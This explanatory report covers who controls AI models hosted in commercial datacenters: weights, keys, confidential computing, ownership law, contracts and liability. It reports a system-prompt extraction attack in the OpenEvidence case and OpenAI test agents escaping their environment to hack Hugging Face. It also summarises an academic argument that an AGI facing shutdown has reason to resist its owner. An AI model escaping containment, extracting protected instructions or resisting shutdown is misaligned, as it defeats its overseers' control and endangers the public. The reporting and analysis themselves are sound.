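# Who Controls a Powerful AI System Running in a Commercial Datacenter: Ownership, Custody and State Power

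## What there is to control in a running AI system

Control over an AI system is the ability to decide what it does, who may use it and whether it keeps running. One person usually has all of this control over an ordinary program on a home computer. Control over a large AI model in a commercial datacenter is divided. One company trained the model, another may run the machines, and at least one government can give orders to both. These parties sometimes want different things.

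Control of a running AI system was for years mostly a subject for AI safety researchers and classified policy discussions. It became a practical issue in early 2026, when the US Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute over the model's military uses. The issue arose again in June, when a US export order applied to Anthropic's newest models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides the question into custody of the model, authority to release it, control of access and the final say over its use.

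### What a model needs before it can answer

A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights. SpaceX, the rocket company that has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, describes them to investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as "internal numerical values" that training adjusts until the model can recognise patterns in data. The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on running a model on someone else's machines without revealing the weights. Modular, a software company, says a model's weights take up between tens of gigabytes and over a terabyte on disk. Even the upper end of that range fits on an ordinary hard drive, so copying a model takes far less work than training one.

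The file does nothing until a serving program loads it onto specialised chips. vLLM, one such program, first claims a chip and checks that it has enough free memory. It then builds the empty structure of the model, loads the weights into it, and reserves memory for requests in progress. When a model is spread over many chips, vLLM runs the same routine for each one.

Engineers call answering requests inference, to distinguish it from training. The chips multiply the user's input, converted to numbers, by the weights, which must be in readable form. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size. This matters for control because, however well the developer protects the weights in storage, a readable copy has to be inside a machine in somebody's building while the model is running.

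That building needs industrial-scale electricity and network connections. The chips, together with their power and networks, are usually called compute. SpaceX's two sites, COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II, together provide about one gigawatt of compute, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX told investors that chip manufacturing, datacenters and power generation are the main limits on the growth of AI, and that its future will be "determined by the control of the physical stack". SpaceX sells capacity in its own datacenters, so it has an interest in that being true, but the physical limits are real.

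Encryption keys are another thing to control. In a design proposed by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer stores the weights encrypted and leaves the key with a separate key-management service. The serving machine sends that service a report, signed by its hardware, of which program it is running, and the service releases the key only if the program is the approved one. Access to the weights then depends on a list of permissions rather than on knowing a secret, so anyone who can edit the list can get the weights. In their example, an intruder takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted file, and grants themselves the right to decrypt it with a simple edit. The developer can reduce that risk by running the key service on its own machines or inside the protected part of the serving machine, but both are harder to build.

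Users also need credentials, such as a password, digital signature or access key, to prove who they are. Staff install software, replace failed chips and decide who gets access, so each of them is a possible route to the model. Some operators have tried to design systems that their own staff cannot get into. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, states in *Isolate data from your own operators* that none of its staff or systems can log in to its Nitro-based servers or read the memory of the machines customers rent on them.

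### The parties, and three ways of having a hold on a model

The developer is the company that trained the model and claims to own it. The datacenter operator runs the building and the machines. Sometimes one company is both, as SpaceX is when it trains its model Grok at COLOSSUS II. Anthropic mostly does not run its own datacenters. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, calculated from the company's filing for its stock market listing that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. This may change, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own datacenters.

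Anthropic rents some of its computing capacity from a competitor, SpaceX. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both COLOSSUS sites, and either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

The owner of the chips can be yet another party. SpaceX's debt grew to about $23 billion at the end of 2025, and The Information's *SpaceX debt grew from $14B in 2024 to $23B in 2025* ties the increase to a $4.5 billion lease deal with the investment firm Valor Equity for equipment such as xAI's chips. A leasing firm doesn't operate the AI system, but it has a claim on the hardware, which could matter if the payments stopped.

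The other parties are the customer, who sends the requests, and the states. The home state is the one whose law governs the developer as a company. Anthropic's home state is the United States, because it is a Delaware corporation with an address in San Francisco, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The territorial state is the one where the datacenter is located. If Claude runs on a machine in Frankfurt, Germany is the territorial state and the United States is still the home state.

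Under international law, a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*). The second principle covers datacenter operators as well as developers. In a sample of 775 datacenter projects outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 48%, weighted by investment value. The figure is rough because they had to use money as a stand-in for computing capacity, but it is large enough to make a datacenter's location a poor guide to who can command its staff.

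Title, custody and legal authority over an AI system are separate. Title is legal ownership, regardless of who holds the property. Custody is physical or technical possession of the machines and files. Legal authority is a state's right to give binding orders to the owner or the custodian. When a customer keeps a necklace in a bank vault, for example, the customer has title, the bank has custody, and a court has the authority to order the bank to open the vault. Unlike a necklace, the weights of a single model can be in a dozen datacenters at once, each with its own custodian and perhaps in a different country.

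Authority over a datacenter also does not guarantee control of it. Several governments may claim authority over the same datacenter. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether any one of them can compel access or restrict use depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

### Five powers

A party's legal position does not determine what it can immediately do to a running model, so it helps to divide control into five practical powers.

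- To use the system is to send it requests and receive its answers.
- To copy it is to make another set of the weights that will run on other machines.
- To change it is to alter the weights, or the software and standing instructions around them, so that the system behaves differently.
- To stop it is to end its service, for one user or for everyone, by any means from a cancelled password to a cut power line.
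- To keep others from it is to decide who does not get the use of it, and to make that decision hold against intruders as well as customers.

These are abilities, which can differ from rights under the law or a contract. An operator that has promised not to copy the weights may still be able to copy them, and a developer may be entitled to take back a model but have no access to the machines that hold it.

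Different parties can easily hold different powers. A paying customer normally has the first and little else. The power to stop the system is the most widely shared, because a running model depends on chips, electricity, keys and permissions, and anyone who controls one of these can stop it. Copying has the most lasting effect, because anyone with a readable copy and enough chips gains the other powers over that copy, and the original developer loses much of its ability to keep others out.

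The operator's control depends heavily on the control plane, the set of administration interfaces behind a cloud service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that services can typically be "shut down, duplicated, or reconfigured" from there, even where staff cannot log in to the machines. Encryption makes duplication much less useful, since an encrypted copy is useless without the key, but it does not prevent a shutdown.

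### One request, from the customer to the chips

Suppose an insurance company in Oregon uses Claude to summarise claims. It subscribes to a service that Anthropic operates and sells through AWS. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the path a request takes.

Before any request is sent, the insurer's administrator gives only some of the company's employees and programs permission to call the model. The insurer can therefore keep others within the company from using the system. It has also accepted Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms that restrict what a customer may do with the model. An employee's program then writes the request and signs it with the insurer's AWS credentials.

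The request arrives at a gateway, where AWS authenticates it. If the credentials and permissions are valid, the gateway creates a token confirming the insurer's identity and forwards it to Anthropic. AWS can block the insurer here, even permanently, without accessing the model.

At the next stage, Anthropic has the power to change the system. It sets the insurer's rate limits, which cap how much the insurer can request in a given time, and decides which models and software versions are available. The insurer can choose a model and write instructions for it, but this affects only the insurer's own requests.

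The model runs on AWS infrastructure, and Anthropic manages the software as a tenant. The readable weights are in the memory of rented machines. Anthropic can copy them, since it put them there. It is harder to establish whether AWS could. If the machines use Nitro, AWS says it has no means of reading their memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such assurances difficult to verify, although a third party has verified Nitro's. Either way, AWS can switch the machines off.

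The model's answer goes back to the insurer. Anthropic has processed the text, and AWS has processed the identity and billing data. The insurer can encrypt its workspace with its own key, held in AWS's key service, but that key gives it no control over the model. The United States is both home state and territorial state for a request that runs in Oregon, and it could issue an order to any of the three companies. It holds none of the five powers directly and gets them through whichever company obeys.

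The insurer could have bought the same model through Amazon Bedrock, a service that AWS runs itself. The two arrangements would look much alike to the insurer's employees, but the powers over the system would be divided differently.

| Power | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude in Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Insurer, within Anthropic's limits; Anthropic | Insurer, within quotas; AWS as operator |
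| Copy | Anthropic; AWS says it cannot read the memory of Nitro machines | AWS, for the copy it received; Anthropic, for its original |
| Change | Anthropic | AWS, for what it installs; Anthropic only by supplying a new version |
| Stop | Anthropic directly; AWS at the gateway or the machines; insurer for itself | AWS directly; Anthropic by asking AWS; insurer for itself |
| Keep others out | AWS checks identity; Anthropic sets terms and limits | AWS, with Anthropic keeping a say in some cases |

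Custody explains most of the difference. When a developer delivers its model to Bedrock, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in accounts that AWS owns, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or the customers' requests. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* confirms that the company's personnel have no access to the machines that do the inference. AWS has also restricted its own staff. Its *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a serving system that no operator can sign in to and that accepts only signed and verified software updates. The power to change what runs there presumably lies with whoever at AWS can get an update signed, and the technician on shift has very little of it.

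Anthropic keeps some control over a model after handing it to AWS. A Bedrock customer can request up to four million tokens (word fragments) of input a minute without further approval from Anthropic, which implies that larger amounts need its approval. Customers need an invitation to use one restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's account managers submit the names that AWS then admits. AWS may also automatically screen requests for breaches of the developer's rules as well as its own, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. But Anthropic can exercise these powers only through AWS. When it had to withdraw two models from Bedrock in June 2026, citing a US export control directive, it asked AWS to revoke everyone's access (InfoQ, 2026).

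On the service that Anthropic runs itself, the machines may not belong to AWS. Anthropic says it might run inference outside AWS for customers whose workspaces were created before September 18, 2026. It rents capacity at COLOSSUS, among other places, and its compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the capacity there was for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). If the insurer's request went there, AWS would still control the gateway, but SpaceX could switch off the machines or end the lease on 90 days' notice. Some of the chips might belong to a leasing firm unknown to the insurer.

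## Whether model weights are the developer's property

A developer claims to own its model's weights wherever the model runs, but no single US law makes the weights its property. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, finds no standalone intellectual property right in an AI system. Instead, copyright protects the code, patents protect some methods, and trade secret law protects the weights and training data.

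The gaps matter most when the developer has no contract with the person it wants to stop. The developer can sue a customer or datacenter operator for breaking a contract, but a hacker who steals the weights or a stranger who finds them online never agreed to one. The developer needs a property right to stop them, because a property right holds against everyone.

### Copyright

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy a work. If copyright covered weights, the developer could sue anyone who copied the file, however they got it. The developer could also license the weights with conditions and treat some breaches as infringement, as software companies do with their code.

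In the United States, however, only a human can be an author. The Copyright Office took that position in 2023 guidance and repeated it in February 2025, and a federal appeals court agreed the following month, according to Mintz's *DC Circuit Court Rules AI Cannot be Author of Copyrighted Work* (2025). The case, Thaler v. Perlmutter, concerned a picture that an AI system had made without any creative contribution from a person. The court left Congress to decide whether the law should change.

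Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, apply the same reasoning to weights. A developer's staff choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The Copyright Office compares prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the client the author. Henderson and Lemley think developers are at least as far removed from the numbers in their weights as a user is from the output of a prompt.

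Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024), which looks at European law, suggests that high-level control of the training process might still be enough for authorship. But it also notes that training results are often unpredictable, which weakens the link between human decisions and the resulting weights.

Even if weights had a human author, copyright might not protect them, because it doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights serve to make a machine work. Kluwer Copyright Blog considers this harder to overcome than the authorship problem, because each weight is a simple instruction that can be expressed only as that number.

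A developer's best answer to the objection that weights are functional and unreadable is probably to compare them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Object code is also functional and unreadable to most people, yet US courts treat copying it as infringement. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote in a readable language, whereas weights are not a translation of any human-written text. Their reply is convincing on authorship but less so on function, since object code is just as functional as weights are.

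A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. Henderson and Lemley are sceptical, because developers don't own most of that data and collecting everything available on the internet isn't a creative selection. Making this argument in court would also help the authors and publishers suing AI companies on the theory that models contain their works. The European Union, unlike the United States, has a separate right in databases, but that right requires a systematic or methodical arrangement. Kluwer Copyright Blog doubts that weights have one, although the EU's top court has accepted a topographical map as a database.

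Model weights may infringe other people's copyright even if no copyright protects the weights themselves. Under US law, a copy must be fixed in a stable medium from which people can perceive the work, if necessary with a machine. *Position* (2026) argues that weights qualify as copies because they are unchanging files on hard drives from which researchers can extract training works. It also argues that adding an output filter later doesn't fix the problem. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds the statute too incoherent to settle the question. A finding of infringement could affect the developer's control of the weights as well as its finances, because US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic defends its use of training data as fair use but warns investors about copyright liability (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld,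 *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, 2026).

### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop everyone else, including independent inventors, from using an invention for a limited time. Weights are unlikely to qualify. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) cites the Digitech decision, under which bare numerical values don't fall into any category of thing that can be patented in the US. A developer can still patent an eligible training method or serving system.

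To get a patent, however, the developer has to describe the invention publicly. Registering a copyright can also disclose information. The Copyright Office may require a copy of the work, and members of the public can ask to see what the applicant deposits, according to Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?*. Whatever the deposit reveals loses trade secret protection, the form of protection that suits weights best.

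### Trade secrets

Trade secret law does not require a human author, and it can protect functional information. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, lists three requirements: the information must not be generally known or easy to find out, it must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret.

Closed weights, which the developer keeps to itself, fit the definition of a trade secret well. Rivals can't look them up, and would save most of the cost of training if they had them. Developers already guard them with encryption and access lists. The owner of a trade secret can sue someone who gets it by improper means, such as theft, or who uses or reveals it in breach of a duty of confidence. A court can order the defendant to stop and to pay damages.

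Model weights can remain a trade secret in someone else's datacenter. The owner of a trade secret loses it by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. When Anthropic delivers a copy of Claude to AWS for Bedrock, a promise of confidentiality therefore helps preserve Anthropic's ownership, as well as giving it grounds to sue AWS over a leak.

Trade secret law doesn't protect a developer against a rival that independently trains an equally good model. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. DeepSeek says it developed its model independently, according to Hrdy's *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*. If that is true, it is a good defence.

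Reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a product, is also legal. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) cites the federal provision that allows it. How this applies to chatbots is less clear. Hrdy asked a panel of trade secret specialists in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several of them laughed. By early 2025, she thought such models could clearly be reverse engineered, at least in part.

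The case in the title of Hrdy's article tests the limits of trade secret protection. OpenEvidence, which offers a medical chatbot, sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway used another person's medical identification number to get unlimited access, then wrote prompts that tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. Hrdy expected the claim to look strong at first, but she doubted that OpenEvidence's terms of use, which nobody negotiates, put users under a duty of confidentiality. Without such a duty, OpenEvidence would have to show that Pathway used improper means. Troutman Pepper Locke raises the more basic question of whether instructions still count as secret if anyone can get them from the model by asking in the right way.

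Weights are safer than system prompts in this respect, since a chatbot can't recite its own weights. But an outsider can imitate the model by asking it a very large number of questions, and courts may or may not treat that as reverse engineering. In software cases, some courts have found that defendants who scraped data used improper means, especially if the terms of use prohibited scraping. Hrdy argues that this shouldn't extend to publicly available models. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law's summary, she argues that federal law makes reverse engineering legal and overrides any state law that would treat it as misappropriation.

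A developer that lets anyone download its weights loses trade secret protection for them. A leak can have the same effect, because information that has become public knowledge can't be a trade secret. The developer can still sue the person who leaked the file, but that does little about everyone who downloads it afterwards. Henderson and Lemley recount that when unofficial copies of Meta's Llama model appeared online in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests under copyright law. Some recipients contested them, and Meta eventually gave up as the copies spread.

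The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* is more pessimistic. It argues that trade secret law, like copyright, is struggling to keep up, and that careful contracts are the only real protection left. This seems right for weights that have become public. But it understates how well trade secret law protects closed weights, because that law applies even to a thief who never signed a contract.

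### Contracts and physical drives

A contract, such as a usage policy, can restrict how a customer uses a model even if the developer has no property right in the model. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that such a lawsuit would succeed. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. If copyright leaves weights and outputs free for anyone to copy, a developer may not be able to regain that control through a contract. US courts disagree about how broadly this principle applies. Henderson and Lemley expect terms that ban customers from building competing models to hold up less well than terms against harmful uses. They don't regret this, because they think the bans discourage honest research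 and limit competition, but they accept that developers would have fewer ways to prevent misuse. They would prefer legislation specifying which uses of AI are allowed.

Developers of closed models rarely need a court to enforce their usage policies. When a political group used OpenAI's technology to make a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI banned the developer's account. It could do this because it controlled access, whether or not a court would have enforced its policy. A company that has released its weights can't cut off a user this way, so its only recourse is to sue.

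Much of the doubt concerns standard terms that customers accept without negotiation. A multibillion-dollar agreement negotiated between a developer and a datacenter operator is probably less open to doubt, particularly in its terms on confidentiality and the return or deletion of files.

Owning the drive that holds a model's weights is different from owning the weights. Someone who buys a novel owns the paper but has no right to print more copies, and a server's owner is in a similar position with a customer's trade secrets. AWS, SpaceX or a leasing firm may own the machine that holds the weights without having any right to use them. The machine's owner can still wipe the drive or refuse to hand it over, but a developer with a copy elsewhere can recover fairly easily. If somebody steals the drive and copies the weights, getting the drive back does not remove the copies.

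### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto and the state

Whether weights are property also affects whether the US government must pay for taking them. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The main precedent for deciding whether weights qualify as property under the clause is a dispute about pesticides.

Monsanto, a chemical company, had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell a pesticide. It had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data. A law that Congress amended in 1978 allowed the EPA to use one company's data to evaluate a later applicant's product, and to disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto sued, and a trial court blocked these provisions.

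In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether data could be property and held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. It reasoned that the Constitution doesn't create property rights, which come from other sources such as state law, and that Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters, recognised trade secrets as property. The Court added that trade secrets resemble other property in many ways, since an owner can transfer them or put them in a trust, and they pass to a trustee in bankruptcy.

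The Supreme Court then asked whether Monsanto, when it invested in the data and handed them over, could reasonably expect the EPA to keep them confidential. That depended on what confidentiality the law guaranteed at the time.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could the EPA's use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing explicit | No |
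| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets | Yes, if Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | Limited protection, with use and disclosure allowed on stated terms | No |

Even for the middle period, Monsanto couldn't stop the EPA. The Court said the trial judge had been wrong to block the law, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. It also read "public use" broadly enough to cover Congress's aims of avoiding duplicate research and getting products to consumers sooner, even though Monsanto's competitors would benefit most directly.

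If the same reasoning applies to AI, closed weights that qualify as a trade secret under state law are property, and a government that seized or published them would probably owe the developer money. But to block the seizure, the developer would have to prove more than ownership. It would have to show that the government had no legal authority to take the weights or had broken some other law.

The part of the decision about expectations should worry developers more. Because pesticides had long been a subject of public concern and regulation, the Court said, Monsanto should have realised that the government might disclose its data unless it had expressly promised not to. The Court also held that giving up data in exchange for permission to sell a product is not a taking, provided the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. If Congress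 required developers to deposit their weights with an agency before selling access to a model, a developer that complied might later have only a weak takings claim. But the Court rejected the EPA's argument that federal law simply overrode Monsanto's property rights under state law, because the Takings Clause would then have "lost all vitality".

Developers might also appeal to freedom of speech if the government restricted what they could do with their weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that this would be difficult. It compares weights to object code, which a federal appeals court declined to protect as speech in a 1999 case about encryption software, although the court later withdrew its opinion. Training algorithms are more likely to be protected, since people use them to communicate ideas to each other.

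### Liability for harm

Control of a model also brings responsibility for what it does. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

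California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on two laws. One prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists what the state wants: $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the business practices law, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. The state also wants court orders to end the practices and the nuisance, which could give a judge some say in how OpenAI tests its models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

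OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It told the Associated Press that since the incident it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

California's case is about what OpenAI built, how it tested it and what it told the public, so the state doesn't need to prove that OpenAI owns the weights. Because OpenAI both developed the model and ran the tests, there was no doubt about whom to sue. Blame would be harder to assign if a model caused harm while another company was running it.

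Florida, which sued OpenAI earlier in 2026, is testing a legal theory that would affect developers more directly. Its lawsuit also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and includes claims for negligence and product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also asks the court to end a "dangerous public nuisance". If courts decide that a chatbot is a product, its maker could be liable for its defects, as a car company is for faulty brakes.

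### Legal rights for AI systems

All of this assumes that an AI system is property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) agree that this is the law today but argue that it will become dangerous. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems at least as capable as humans that can pursue long-term goals on their own. They don't assume that such systems would be conscious.

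Their argument uses game theory. Suppose a company owns an AGI whose goals only partly match the company's. The company would do better to switch the system off or reprogram it, and the law would allow that. The AGI can predict this, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act sooner and more forcefully. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by trying to disable the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

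Salib and Goldstein would give AGIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can. An AGI could then offer a cure for a deadly cancer in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Every such deal would leave both sides a little better off, and the prospect of many more would give both sides more to gain from peace than from winning a conflict. They think a right not to be switched off wouldn't keep the peace by itself, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and because it would help one side only at the other's expense.

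A developer's title would mean much less under this proposal, because the developer could no longer cancel its system's agreements or keep everything the system earned.

The proposal depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people will have something to sell for longer than many think, because even an AGI that was better than humans at everything might gain by doing what it did best and paying people for the rest. They admit the rights wouldn't prevent every catastrophic conflict.

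Liability is another difficulty. If an AI system could be responsible for its own actions, a company might try to escape a lawsuit like California's by blaming the system. Salib and Goldstein want to explore legal duties for AGIs, but they think rights have to come first, because threatening to punish a system that already expects its owner to switch it off would achieve little. Their argument explains why an AGI might obey the law once it had something to lose, but it doesn't show that the company that built it should pay any less.

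Some US states have rejected AI personhood. Idaho prohibited it in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law bars the state's government bodies, including its courts, from recognising an AI system as a legal person.

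## What the company that runs the datacenter can do

A datacenter operator usually has no right to use a developer's model for its own purposes, but it has the machines the model runs on. What it can do to the model depends on how the developer hosts it, any protections built into the hardware, and the contract between the two companies.

### Four ways to house a model

A developer that owns both the building and the machines, as SpaceX does at COLOSSUS, has no separate operator. It holds the passwords and encryption keys, and its staff control the main switch. But it still needs electricity. In July 2026, the Chinese business site TMTPost reported in *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* that plaintiffs had asked a court to order SpaceX to turn off the gas turbines that power COLOSSUS II, alleging that the company was running them without the required permits. Such an order could also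 affect Anthropic, which rents capacity there.

A developer can instead put its own machines in rented space, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord supplies power, cooling and network connections. It can turn off the electricity or lock the doors, but it has no account on the machines, so its staff would have to tamper with the hardware to read any data on them.

The machines may belong to another company. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes instead of cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

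In a leased cluster, the operator owns the machines and gives the developer exclusive use of them. The developer installs its own software and model weights. The operator has to repair the machines, so it usually keeps a way to restart them and update their built-in software. Without special protection, someone with that access might be able to read the machines' memory.

The operator has the most control in a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, where it receives a copy of the model and sells access to its own customers.

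| | Own site | Rented space | Leased cluster | Managed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power | Developer; electricity supplier | Landlord; developer | Operator | Cloud company |
| Suspend the account | Developer | Landlord can end the lease but runs no accounts | Operator, for the whole cluster | Cloud company, for any customer |
| Read memory | Developer | Developer; landlord only by tampering | Developer; operator, unless the hardware prevents it | Cloud company, unless it has locked out its own staff |
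| Copy weights | Developer | Developer; landlord only by tampering or theft | Developer; operator, if it can read memory or get the key | Cloud company, from its copy; developer, from the original |
| Answer a court order | Developer | Developer for the model; landlord for entry to the building | Developer for the model; operator for machines and account records | Cloud company for its copy and customer records; developer for the original |

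A court can order a company to hand over only what it can produce. A colocation landlord can let officers in to seize a server, but it can't decrypt the drives. A cloud company that runs a managed service might be able to comply without the developer's help. Cloud companies commonly promise to tell a customer about a legal demand before answering it, if the law allows it. Foreign authorities can make similar demands of a company they have power over.

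### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is hardware protection meant to keep a machine's operator from reading what runs on it. It could give the developer in a leased cluster nearly as much secrecy as it would have on its own site. A typical system works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor and publishes certificates that let outsiders check the signatures.
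2. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it is loading. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The developer's key service sends the machine a random number. The processor signs this number together with the fingerprint, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Engineers call this proof attestation.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs. If they match, it sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the approved program can open it.
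5. The program decrypts the weights inside a protected area. The processor encrypts everything it writes from there to the main memory, so an operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

The AI chips need protection too, because they do most of the computation. Nvidia's H100 chip can produce its own attestation, and it exchanges encrypted data with the main processor. The data are unencrypted inside the chip's package, but the hardware blocks access from outside. Calculation still needs unencrypted data, so confidential computing doesn't literally keep data encrypted "in use", although people often describe it that way.

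If it works, confidential computing prevents the operator's staff from reading the weights or making a usable copy. It also stops them from secretly replacing the approved program with one that leaks the weights, because the new program would have a different fingerprint and wouldn't get the key. It can't protect against mistakes in the developer's own approved program.

Confidential computing also can't keep the model running, because the operator still controls the electricity and the network and can refuse to start the program.

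The protection against reading isn't perfect either. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment could defeat the protections on modern Intel and AMD processors. Some of the attacks also let the researchers forge attestations. The chip makers said they hadn't designed these products to withstand physical attacks.

That limitation is serious here because the datacenter operator has physical access. Confidential computing is still useful against a curious technician or a hacker with an administrator's password. An operator that wanted to steal the weights would have to plan a physical attack on the machines running its own customer's model, which is much riskier than reading a file.

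The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, since the manufacturer vouches for the signing keys. This is a particular problem when the manufacturer and the operator are the same company. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as on Nvidia and AMD chips. When Amazon runs Trainium chips in its own datacenter, an attestation from those chips would ultimately depend on Amazon's word.

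### The contracts

Hardware can't stop an operator from switching off a model, so a developer has to rely on its contract to prevent this. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the main terms that Anthropic disclosed in October. OpenAI has made no comparable public filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) estimates the size of OpenAI's contracts from company announcements and suppliers' filings.

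| Agreement | Size | Publicly known ways to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon | At least $110.0 billion through April 2036 | Anthropic can leave if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Anthropic and Google | About $114.5 billion through July 2033 | Same as for Amazon |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion through May 2033 | Same as for Amazon; Anthropic can also cancel some capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
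| Anthropic and SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Either company can leave on 90 days' notice, after an initial period |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | $250 billion | None |
| OpenAI and Oracle | About $300 billion | None |

In November, Anthropic raised its figure for the Google commitment to about $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

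Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft these minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity, so the exit terms protect the suppliers' income more than they protect Anthropic's service. They cover when Anthropic can leave, not when a supplier can suspend it. Standard cloud contracts let the provider suspend a customer for breaking the rules or creating a security risk. A customer as large as Anthropic can negotiate its own terms, but the public can't check all of them because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed.

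If a supplier cut off Anthropic without a valid reason, Anthropic could sue for breach of contract, but any damages would come long after the shutdown. Meanwhile, Anthropic could lose business quickly, because many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Some might move to the supplier that cut Anthropic off, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have competing models.

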